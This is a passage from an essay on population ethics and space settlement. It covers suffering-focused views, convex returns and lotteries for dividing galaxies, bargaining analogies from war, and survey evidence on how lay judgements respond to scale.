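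Tomasik is unsure which is right and thinks all three lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. That is plausible for the first two, since any very large civilisation will probably contain some extreme suffering. But people with a negative-leaning view can reach opposite conclusions about settling space, depending on the factor they use.

The pure view is the easiest to attack. Hurka objects that it implies we should create nothing rather than a world where billions are ecstatically happy and one person briefly has a toothache. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* calls the view trivially false for a similar reason, but adds that few people believe it. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create such worlds, and that rival theories have worse implications in equally abstract cases. They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. On their account, a life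 can at best be flawless, and empty space is already "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful".

A threshold avoids the toothache problem but, like a sufficiency line, can look arbitrary. Vinding sets it by the victim's own judgement. He gives absolute priority to suffering that people find so unbearable that they can't consent to it however hard they try, and that they think no good could outweigh. This gives the threshold a rationale, although a tiny increase in pain could still push someone over it. Thresholds also appeal to some philosophers who don't focus on suffering. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, uses one so that the total view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and a similar result about suffering.

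### Why suffering might come first

The best argument for these views is that one person's happiness doesn't relieve another's pain. Vinding imagines two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride and the other would hate it, but both are perfectly fine on the ground. He thinks common sense favours keeping them off, arguably even if many more children would enjoy the ride. Parfit similarly held that benefits to people who are well off can't compensate for someone else's burdens, though he believed other people's good lives could compensate for some bad ones.

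Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses a thought experiment to separate the person who feels pain from the one who benefits. Someone at the beach may gladly walk over hot sand to reach the sea. If a computer instead created experiences unconnected by memory or anticipation, using 10% of its power for moments of walking on hot sand and 90% for moments of swimming, running the program would be much less obviously worthwhile, because nobody who feels the sand gets to swim.

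In another of the essay's examples, we can either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or help a thousand miserable beings on an inhabited one. Many people would help the thousand, but perhaps only because they don't value creating new people. A third example avoids this problem. A thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment, and a building collapse will kill them in ten minutes whatever we do. Releasing a gas that makes them euphoric until then seems nice but hardly urgent. Turning a thousand people's mild pain into agony, by contrast, would obviously matter a great deal.

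These judgements matter more as populations grow. Vinding asks whether very happy lives for 99.999999% of 10³² people could justify lives of extreme suffering for the other 10²⁴, which is over a hundred trillion times the present human population.

Vinding also cites a Future of Life Institute survey of more than 14,000 people, in which minimising suffering was the most popular goal for a future civilisation, well ahead of maximising positive experiences. He acknowledges that respondents may think suffering can be more intense than happiness, or is easier to bring about. Someone can also choose that goal and still accept some suffering for enough happiness. For example, most societies allow people to drive for pleasure, knowing that some bystanders will die painfully. A defender of suffering-focused views can reply that those bystanders usually benefit from living in such a society, while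 someone whose whole life is torture gets nothing in return.

### When expansion makes things worse

The value function V(R) gives the value of R units of resources when they are put to their best use. On the pure view, the best use of a spare galaxy may be to leave it empty, so extra resources never lower V(R). We need a separate curve for the value of what a civilisation would actually do with R units of settled resources.

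Suppose settling space provides R units of resources, and a fraction e of them produces suffering, at one unit of suffering per unit of resources. If happiness counts for nothing, the value of settlement is −eR. Returns are linear and negative, so settling twice as many galaxies is twice as bad.

Now suppose a fraction h produces equally intense happiness, and that each unit of happiness has w times the weight of a unit of suffering. The value is then (wh − e)R, which is positive only if w is greater than e/h. The table shows the value of settling 10,000 galaxies if 9,000 of them produce happiness.

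| Weight of happiness (w) | Value if 100 galaxies produce suffering | Value if 1 galaxy produces suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total utilitarianism) | 8,900 | 8,999 |
| 1/80 | 12.5 | 111.5 |
| 1/100 | −10 | 89 |
| 1/1,000 | −91 | 8 |
| 0 (pure negative utilitarianism) | −100 | −1 |

With 100 galaxies of suffering, the sign changes at w = 1/90. Someone who weights suffering 80 times as heavily as happiness would therefore want all 20 billion galaxies settled on these terms, while someone who weights it 100 times as heavily would want none settled. On a lexical-threshold view, settlement is worse than nothing in both columns if any of the suffering is beyond the threshold.

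Value can also rise and then fall as resources grow. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that many people see diminishing returns in happiness and other goods, but not in extreme suffering. Suppose S settled stars produce S/(S + 1) units of good and S/10,000 units of bad. Net value peaks at 0.98 with 99 stars, then declines, and any civilisation with more than 9,999 stars is worse than none. Someone with this view would want a small civilisation and would give something up to stop it from growing.

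### How much suffering to expect

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) points out that humanity could survive without creating a utopia. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a roughly 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, or simulate animals and people in enormous numbers. They might also rely on programs that work enough like our brains' pain processes to suffer.

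Space settlement could reduce suffering if humans found miserable creatures on other planets and helped them. The philosopher David Pearce calls such efforts "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that they would outweigh the suffering that settlement creates. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds. Even if it rescued every suffering animal within reach, it would probably add more suffering than it removed unless suffering was extremely rare among the new minds.

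If humans stay at home, aliens may settle the same galaxies. Suppose alien settlement would cause 1 unit of suffering, and settlement guided by humane values would cause 0.5. Humane settlement is better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But competition or a rogue AI might displace humane values. If there is an even chance of that, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, human settlement would cause 0.75 units on average. It would then be better only if the chance of aliens coming were above 75%, and Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

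Tomasik's 70% is a personal estimate of the chance that suffering would increase, not of how much it would increase. Vinding cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that a civilisation spread across space would probably end up in constant war. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, agrees that the risk of suffering belongs in the debate but considers this prediction of constant war largely flawed.

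### A few computers or every galaxy

People who oppose settlement might still want resources for themselves. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, says that negative utilitarians would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts, because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything. Their demand for resources for this research is therefore satiable.

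Suffering-focused views become resource-hungry if other people would settle any galaxy that holders of these views don't control. Keeping a galaxy empty then prevents e units of suffering, so the benefit grows in proportion to the number of galaxies they control, up to all of them. Rescue missions could also take a lot of resources. If each galaxy's worth of resources could end the suffering in one other galaxy, and 20,000 galaxies contained suffering, returns would be linear up to 20,000 galaxies' worth of resources and zero after that.

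The pure suffering-focused view puts a ceiling on value, since no outcome is better than one without suffering. The resources needed to reach that ceiling depend on what everyone else does.

### Safeguards instead of galaxies

In a bargain, a suffering-focused party would usually gain much more by lowering e, the fraction of settled resources that produce suffering, everywhere than by keeping its own galaxies empty. Suppose it controls 1% of the 20 billion affectable galaxies, and e is 1%. If it keeps its share empty and others settle the rest, the resources of 198 million galaxies will produce suffering. If it instead gives up its share in return for safeguards that reduce e to 0.01%, others will settle everything, but the resources of only 2 million galaxies will produce suffering.

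The settlers can gain too. If the safeguards reduce what they get from each galaxy by 0.5%, settling all the galaxies gives them 99.5% of the maximum, compared with 99% without the bargain. If the safeguards reduce it by 5%, however, the settlers would end up with only 95%, and the suffering-focused party's 1% share would be too small to make up for the reduction. The bargain would then work only if the settlers also cared about suffering or were satiable enough not to mind the loss.

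Tomasik proposes a similar trade. Many groups might want to run programs that suffer, and negative utilitarians could give them stars and planets in exchange for using programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. In another example, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective method that causes them pain. Because a ban would be costly, the two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This protects the most valuable uses while preventing much of the suffering.

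Bargaining is harder when suffering is part of what the other side values. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control, so if winning is worth 100 to each, both expect 50 from a fight. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Some copies of everything would remain, and robots or simulations that don't suffer could replace some animals. Tomasik estimates that each side would get about 60. The ecologists can give up 60% of the animals and lose only 40% of the value because their returns diminish. But an ecologist who considers real predation essential would not accept robots.

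Safeguards are also harder to check than borders. Our supercluster of galaxies is about 110 million light years across, so Tomasik calculates that a parliament at its centre would need 110 million years to hear from its farthest members and send back a decision. Whoever controlled a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors long before anyone elsewhere found out. He suggests that the parties agree on terms before the first probes leave, or that each galaxy have a mix of factions that can watch one another. Even then, a promise to use painless programs would offer little protection against someone who threatened to create suffering on purpose.

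### The empty-universe objection

On the pure view, no universe could be better than an empty one. Critics conclude that people who hold this view should painlessly kill everyone if they could. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, calls this the traditional rebuttal of negative utilitarianism and tries to avoid it by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

Vinding accepts part of the objection. He thinks it would in theory be right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life if the only alternative were to let extreme suffering continue. He asks those who find this absurd whether they would press a button to create a world with that much suffering.

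Other suffering-focused philosophers add duties that rule out killing. Jamie Mayerfeld holds that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being to be tortured for life, but he is sure that destroying sentient life, even painlessly, would be wrong. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who would end suffering by destroying the world to an oncologist who would cure cancer by killing the patient. These objections to killing concern beings who already exist. They give no reason to fill empty galaxies with new ones, so people who accept them can still oppose space settlement.

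Knutsson and Vinding also point out that total utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would favour killing everyone, even painfully, if enough happier beings would replace them. This is a good reply to total utilitarians, but a critic who believes in a right to life can reject both theories.

The practical reasons for cooperation are stronger. Tomasik expects someone to develop the technology for settling space regardless of what suffering reducers do, and its developers will probably be eager to use it. Suppose opponents have one chance in 1,000 of stopping settlement completely, while a bargain would certainly prevent a tenth of the suffering. The bargain then prevents 100 times as much suffering in expectation. Tomasik also worries that hostility would turn suffering reducers into a despised group with no influence over how settlement happens.

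This argument depends on suffering reducers being weak. If they had an even chance of stopping settlement, the same bargain would prevent only a fifth as much suffering as trying to stop it, leaving aside any harm the attempt might do. Vinding thinks that harm would be serious, since a failed attempt to end sentient life could make the future less stable and less compassionate. He therefore suggests that even people who care only about minimising suffering should adopt a firm rule against trying to destroy the world.

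## Convex returns and the case for lotteries

Suffering reducers who tried to stop all settlement of space would be gambling for everything, and with poor odds they would do better to bargain. People with convex returns have more reason to gamble, because each unit of resources adds more value than the one before. If someone values a share s of all resources at s², the first 1% provides 0.01% of the achievable value and the last 1% about 2%. Two people with these values would both prefer a coin toss for everything to an equal split.

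### Who might have convex returns

Some projects are almost worthless until they are nearly complete. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. If he cares mainly about having the complete set, the last few coins are worth more to him than the first few hundred. On a larger scale, someone might want to run an enormous computation that gives no answer until it finishes.

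Forethought notes that many past moral outlooks held that one religion, nation or empire had to be the dominant force. For people who want such dominance, extra resources add little until they approach the level that secures control, and little again beyond it, so returns are convex only below that level.

People who prize purity can have convex returns too. Someone who wants the universe free of human interference may think that settling the first galaxy does the most damage, and that it hardly matters whether people settle 80% or 90% of the rest.

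Connections between people are another possible source of convex returns. A population of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of possible friendships. But each person can have only so many friends, and the expansion of space will cut off contact between distant groups of galaxies. Returns from connections would therefore become linear at the largest scales.

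In all these cases, returns are convex because of what people value, but they can also be convex because of how resources produce value. Suppose two utilitarians with different ideas of happiness need the same infrastructure, which takes 40% of all resources, before they can create any happy minds. If they split everything equally and build separately, each has only 10% left for minds. If they toss a coin for everything, the winner has 60% left, so each can expect 30% on average. But if they share the infrastructure, each can have 30% for certain, a solution that isn't available to two collectors who both want the complete set.

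### Why two convex parties prefer a lottery

Let Maya and Leo each value a share s of everything at s². An equal split gives each of them 0.5² = 0.25. A fair coin toss for everything gives each of them an even chance of 1 or 0, so its expected value is 0.5, and both prefer it to the split. A lottery is also better for both than an unequal split if each person's chance of winning equals the share they would have received.

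| Maya's share, or her chance of everything | Division: value to Maya and Leo | Lottery: value to Maya and Leo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.49 and 0.09 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.81 and 0.01 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

The proof works for any convex curve. If nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1, a convex curve never rises above the straight line between its end points, so V(s), the value of a share s, is at most s. An s chance of everything is worth exactly s, so it is at least as good as a guaranteed share of s. The same comparison holds for Leo with 1 − s. So for every division, some lottery is at least as good for both parties, and it is strictly better if both curves are strictly convex and each party would have received something.

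We can also see this on a graph with Maya's value, u, on one axis and Leo's value, v, on the other. Each division of the resources is a point, and together the points form the frontier of what the two can achieve by dividing. If both value a share s at s², the frontier is the curve √u + √v = 1, which bows inward towards the corner where both get nothing. Lotteries between the two end points lie on the straight line u + v = 1, which is outside the curve everywhere except at its ends. If both had concave returns, the frontier would bulge outward past this line, and dividing would be better than a lottery.

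### When only one party is convex

Now suppose Maya's rival is Omar, who values a share s at √s. If Maya gets 75% and Omar 25%, her value is 0.5625 and his is 0.5. A coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so this division is better for Maya and just as good for Omar. Any division that gives Maya between about 71% and 75% is at least as good as the toss for both of them.

Two parties can both accept a division in place of the toss only if the smallest guaranteed shares they would accept add up to no more than 100%. Maya needs 71% and Omar needs 25%, for a total of 96%, so there are enough resources to satisfy both. Maya and Leo would need 142%, and Maya and someone with linear returns, who needs 50%, would need 121%. For either of these pairs, the toss is better than any division for at least one party.

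Maya and Omar can still benefit from a lottery. Suppose they agree to a 73% chance that Maya gets eight-ninths of everything and Omar one-ninth, and a 27% chance that Omar gets everything. Maya's expected value is then 0.577 and Omar's is 0.513, so both do better than with the 75–25 division. Omar values his first ninth a third as much as he values everything, so it makes sense to guarantee him that share and gamble only with the rest.

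### One draw or many

Tossing a separate coin for each of the 20 billion affectable galaxies would almost certainly leave Maya with very close to half of them, since the typical deviation is only about 70,000 galaxies. Her expected value with n independent tosses is 0.25 + 1/(4n). One toss gives her 0.5, two give 0.375, ten give 0.275, and 20 billion give almost exactly the 0.25 she would get from an equal split.

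A party with convex returns therefore needs a single draw that decides everything. Settling disputes region by region, or holding a new draw in each generation, would remove most of the benefit. Taking turns would do the same, because it divides time instead of space.

Small lotteries are useful for a different problem, which is sharing goods that may be hard to split individually, such as construction contracts. Fearon (1995) reports in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate these contracts among families. A family that wins some of the contracts still gets much of what it wants.

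### Why people insure and gamble

If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a person who maximises expected utility will never accept a fair bet, yet many people buy lottery tickets at worse than fair odds. The economist Alfred Marshall concluded that utility maximisation doesn't explain choices about risk. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, describes how Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage instead proposed, in 1948, a utility curve with both concave and convex stretches, so that one person could reasonably buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

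For example, a shop assistant might insure her savings because losing them would mean poverty. She might also buy lottery tickets because a large prize would let her buy the shop, while the few dollars she spends on them make little difference to her life. Buschena and Zilberman (1992), in *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels*, develop this explanation for people whose wealth can move them from one social status to another. Appelbaum and Katz, in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, describe the curve as concave again at high levels of wealth. They attribute its shape to markets limiting what people can do with their money, which would make the convex stretch partly a result of how money produces value.

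Friedman and Savage argued that people only need to behave as if they consulted a "wiggly utility curve" before buying a ticket, and that the theory should be judged by its predictions. Pryor, in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, found that their ideas could accurately predict which precapitalist societies gambled. But people may also buy tickets because they enjoy the suspense or overestimate their chances, so gambling is weak evidence that anyone's values are convex. It is even weaker evidence about how people value galaxies, because a curve that is convex around the price of a shop could have any shape at a trillion times that amount.

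### War as a costly lottery

Fearon uses the same ideas to explain when rivals can settle peacefully. In his example, two states can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight a war for all of it, with an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each on average, so if neither likes risk, both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

This range of peaceful bargains can disappear if the parties love risk. Suppose Maya and Leo would each have an even chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of the value of everything. War would be worth 0.4 to each, compared with 0.25 for an equal split. No other division would satisfy both, because each would need at least 63% of the resources. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. He compares a leader who loves risk to a compulsive gambler, and says the leader's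 repeated bets can be expected to end in the destruction of the state. Maya would also keep accepting fair bets, so if she started with 10% of everything, she would have a 90% chance of ending up with nothing.

Indivisible stakes can also remove peaceful bargains. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. The princes could have taken turns, but Fearon thinks this would have violated too many conventions to work domestically. He is generally sceptical that stakes are indivisible by nature, since states can add money or other issues to a deal. For instance, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

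In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that there is an agreement better than war even when the stakes are indivisible or the parties love risk. War is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. The parties could instead hold a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing, which would give Maya and Leo an expected 0.5 each instead of 0.4. On this account, wars over indivisible stakes happen because the parties can't trust each other to accept the lottery's result.

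### Is the lottery fair?

A fair toss gives Maya and Leo the same chance, and both prefer it to an equal split, but it leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. Someone who judges fairness only by the final distribution will prefer the equal split, but must then overrule the choice both parties would make. A loser who understood the odds and agreed to them would also find it hard to claim unfair treatment.

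That reply is much weaker when the parties are large groups. Leo's descendants never agreed to the toss, and neither did members of his community who opposed it. A lottery for everything also gives one side all the power, and Forethought warns that concentrated power makes it less likely that the correct moral view has any influence. These are good reasons to guarantee everyone a decent minimum before the lottery. A party with convex returns loses little from this guarantee. If Maya and Leo set aside 1% of all resources for that minimum, the toss is still worth 0.49 to each.

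Equal chances are fair only if the parties have equal claims. A party that controls 10% of the resources can hardly expect even odds against one that controls 90%. But if the smaller party values a share s of the resources at s², a 10% chance of getting everything is still ten times as good for it as keeping its 10%.

### What would bind the loser

Someone who loses the lottery and gets nothing has little reason to keep the agreement. Suppose Leo loses the toss but would have a 10% chance of winning a war that destroyed half the value of everything. Fighting would be worth 0.05 to him, compared with 0 for accepting the result. Powell compares the problem to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court after the ruling.

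A consolation prize for the loser would have to be large to deter Leo, who would need about 22% of everything before he preferred keeping it to fighting. A smaller prize could deter someone whose curve is steep at first, such as the shop assistant, because they would be risking something they value highly.

The timing of the draw also matters. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, because a party that expects to become weaker may fight while it still can. A draw between two armed parties creates such a shift, since the loser has to give up its strength. The draw would be safer if it took place before either side reached the resources, or if a third party held them until the result was known. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. An AI that enforced the draw would have to be stronger than the loser and independent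 of the winner, and both sides would have to trust it before they knew who had won.

### The charge of extreme fanaticism

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill set convex moral views aside as very implausible. They object that such views violate separability, since they make the value of one galaxy depend on what happens in the others. They also call them "ultra-fanatical", because their holders would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

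How far this objection applies depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose settling faster would provide 0.1% more resources. Someone with linear returns would accept an extinction risk of up to about 0.1% in exchange, and someone who values R units of resources at R² would accept about 0.2%. If value rose with the thousandth power of resources, the acceptable risk would be 63%. If value doubled with every additional star, the acceptable extinction risk for one more star would be 50%.

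Even mild convexity leads to extreme choices when the guaranteed option is small. Maya would give up a guaranteed perfect Milky Way for a chance of getting everything, as long as that chance was above one in 4 × 10²⁰. On a linear view, the chance would have to be above one in 20 billion.

Someone with a convex view could reply that fanaticism isn't a decisive objection. Wilkinson argues that rejecting every fanatical choice also causes serious problems. Barrett answers in *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive and that common sense requires something more moderate. Even if Wilkinson is right, his argument helps Maya only to a limited extent, because it supports accepting long odds for enormous prizes but not valuing the last galaxy more than the first.

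A more promising response is to deny that the view is a theory of impartial value. Someone who wants to complete a collection, or to keep a wilderness untouched, has a particular project and need not claim that the value of the universe is proportional to the square of the number of happy people in it. Such a project also has a natural end. Its holder might take desperate gambles to complete it, but once it is complete, no larger prize could tempt them to risk it.

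A convex theory of impartial value would probably give little reason to hold a lottery. The curve hardly matters if alien civilisations have already produced 1,000 times as much good as humanity could add, and the same is true of a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. For example, if value is the square of all the good, using half of the resources within reach would then add 49.99% as much value as using all of them. A guaranteed half would therefore be almost exactly as good as a 50% chance of all of them.

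## What lay judgements about scale show

Most people have no explicit theory of how value rises with resources, so researchers infer their views from their answers to particular questions. These answers often barely change when a number in the question, such as how many birds or lives would be saved, becomes a hundred times larger. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. People may have satiable values and care little about the extra birds or lives, or they might care if they could picture the difference between a million and a billion. This matters for dividing galaxies, because people with satiable values would stay content with a small share, while people who had misjudged the quantities might regret accepting one.

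### Birds and lives at risk

The best-known example concerns migrating birds that drown in uncovered ponds of waste oil. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a new edition of a 1992 study, describes a survey in which shoppers in Atlanta said how much their households would pay for nets that would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Each shopper saw only one of the numbers. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average answer by 10%. Someone with linear returns who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should pay $8,000 to save 200,000.

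A limited budget doesn't explain why payments were already flat at $80, even though few households could afford $8,000. The survey's wording may have hidden the difference between the three numbers of birds, since it described them as well under 1%, under 1% and about 2% of all the birds. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species would see little difference between them. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which hardly depends on the number of birds.

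Large sums depended on this dispute because Exxon, which held the copyright in the bird study, faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A 1993 article in *Choices*, an agricultural economics magazine, argued that surveys like this one had serious measurement problems, though they were the only technique then available for measuring such losses. The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's estimate of the damage, replied in 1997 that poor survey design explained results like the one about birds. In most of the surveys he reviewed, people would pay significantly more for more of a good.

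Carson's review is good evidence against completely flat values, but it doesn't show that values are linear. The tests it reviews check only whether people pay more for the larger amount. A logarithmic curve would pass, as would a bounded curve that hasn't levelled off yet. William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train similarly argued in a 2012 review that a survey can pass such a test without showing an adequate response to scope.

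Some judgements don't fit any curve on which value rises with the number of lives saved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people consider it more beneficial to save a fixed number of lives when fewer are at risk, such as when clean water would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 rather than 250,000. In another experiment, participants said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. By these standards, a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the rarer disease would deserve the money, but one that saved 50,000 from the more common disease would not. Someone with satiable values might be indifferent between saving 9,000 and 50,000 people, but would have no reason to prefer saving 9,000.

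*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that people can even give less help as the number of victims grows. Satiability can't explain that either, since someone who loses interest in further victims still has no reason to give less to the first ones.

Other questions measure how people judge a donor's character, not how they value the outcome. In *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, participants had almost equally positive impressions of a person who gave $50 a month and one who gave $15. They may still have thought that $50 does more good.

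### Adding happy people

Questions about whole populations are closer to the choice between one galaxy and many. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 American participants in total. In one, participants imagined adding one extremely happy person to a world and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already had 10 billion people, all in a neutral state. Most participants therefore don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. Over 98% thought the question made sense.

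The lower rating for the full world fits the view that adding people is more valuable when the population is small. It also fits a concern for average happiness, since one more person hardly changes the average for 10 billion people. But someone who cared only about the average would have rated the addition very close to 4, which meant "equally good".

In another experiment, participants rated which of two civilisations they would prefer to come into existence. Both would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no overpopulation or shortage of resources. They differed only in size. In the table, 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller one, and 4 is no preference.

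| Number of people at any time | Everyone happy | Everyone neutral | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

As the populations being compared grew, the preference for the larger happy civilisation weakened and then reversed, so that participants on average slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. On a logarithmic curve the preference should have stayed equally strong, because every tenfold increase adds the same value, and on a linear curve it should have grown. Participants' median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, about a five-thousandth of the present world population, though the instructions didn't rule out other human populations elsewhere.

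A satiable person would be indifferent between one billion and ten billion happy people, so a preference for fewer suggests that something other than satiation is involved. Several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though they had accepted that there would be none. The ratings for neutral lives support this explanation, since they fell by 1.17 points from the smallest pair to the largest, compared with 1.41 points for happy lives. Most of the decline therefore seems to reflect a dislike of very large societies rather than a belief that happiness matters less when there is more of it.

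By contrast, the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger at larger population sizes, which supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's suggestion that many people see diminishing returns in happiness but not in extreme suffering.

Participants also gave suffering more weight than happiness, but not overwhelmingly more. In one experiment, they said what percentage of people in a world of 1,000 would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average was about 76% when happiness felt like falling in love and suffering felt like torture. When both were mild and equally intense, the average was about 62% and the most common answer was 51%. These averages imply that happiness has between about a third and three-fifths of the weight of suffering. In the earlier example of settling 10,000 galaxies, 100 of them miserable, settlement was worthwhile if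 happiness had more than a ninetieth of the weight of suffering, so the average participant's weights would clearly favour it.

People are much stricter about actions than about whole worlds. Caviola and colleagues cite a pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. So someone may think a world with some suffering is good overall but still refuse to help create it.

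### How bad extinction seems

If people valued a vast future in proportion to its size, they should think extinction far worse than a catastrophe that humanity could survive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. The study classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the difference between 80% and 100% of people dying was greater than the difference between none and 80%.

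Different groups of participants read different versions. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. The last described a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way".

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
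|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

A reminder a few sentences long doubled the percentage in both countries, so many of the original answers probably came from not thinking about the future rather than from a settled view that it doesn't matter. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The higher figures for zebras and sterility suggest that sympathy for the victims also draws attention away from the future, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant.

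In a separate American sample, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. Some people may therefore think extinction is not uniquely bad because they don't expect a wonderful future, even if they would value one highly.

None of these percentages measures how many people have linear values. Suppose someone would be completely satisfied with one happy planet. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people is terrible, but the survivors could rebuild and eventually have everything this person hopes for. Extinction would prevent that permanently. Someone who wants 20 billion galaxies would find extinction uniquely bad for the same reason. The experiment can therefore show whether people take the future into account, but not how much of it would satisfy them.

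*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Yet the median participant thought the probability would have to reach 30% in the United States, or 40% in China, before reducing it should be society's highest priority.

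These thresholds are hard to explain by satiability alone. Even someone who cares only about people now alive would count eight billion deaths from extinction, so a 5% chance of it means 400 million expected deaths. But participants may have doubted that more spending would reduce the risk much, and may have had reasons to favour healthcare or poverty relief that don't depend on the number of lives saved.

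### Telling error from value

If people fail to respond to a number because it means little on its own, showing them two numbers side by side should help. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people often need a comparison to evaluate quantities, and comparing two options takes longer and makes their reasoning more quantitative. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* describes two charities, one farther from its fundraising goal than the other. Participants who saw both gave an average of 65 to the charity farther from its goal and 35 to the other. Among participants who saw only one, the averages were 56 and 51, which was not a statistically significant difference.

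The bird survey showed each person only one number, so this problem may partly explain its results. But the participants who preferred one billion happy people to ten billion saw both numbers together, and the instructions made clear that the civilisations differed only in size. They can't have overlooked the larger number, though they may not have grasped how much larger it was.

People can also become less concerned about the largest stakes when they compare them with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank eight issues, placed it on average behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranking is more useful for predicting what people would give up, since people can agree that one thing is the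 top priority without having to choose it over anything else.

#### Arithmetic and reflection

Many participants misunderstood the quantities. In one of the population experiments, about a quarter couldn't say what 0 meant on a happiness scale from −100 to +100, although the instructions had defined it as neutral. In another, participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40. Total happiness is 240,000 in both populations, but only 35% of participants worked out the total for the first.

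However, participants strongly preferred the smaller, happier population, and the result was similar among those who had answered every question about averages and totals correctly. This suggests that many people really do value a high average, because someone who cared only about the total would have been indifferent.

Caviola and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection by telling some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". Everyone compared 1,000 people at level 100 with various larger populations. In the table, 1 means favouring the smaller, happier population and 7 means favouring the larger one.

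| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at level 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

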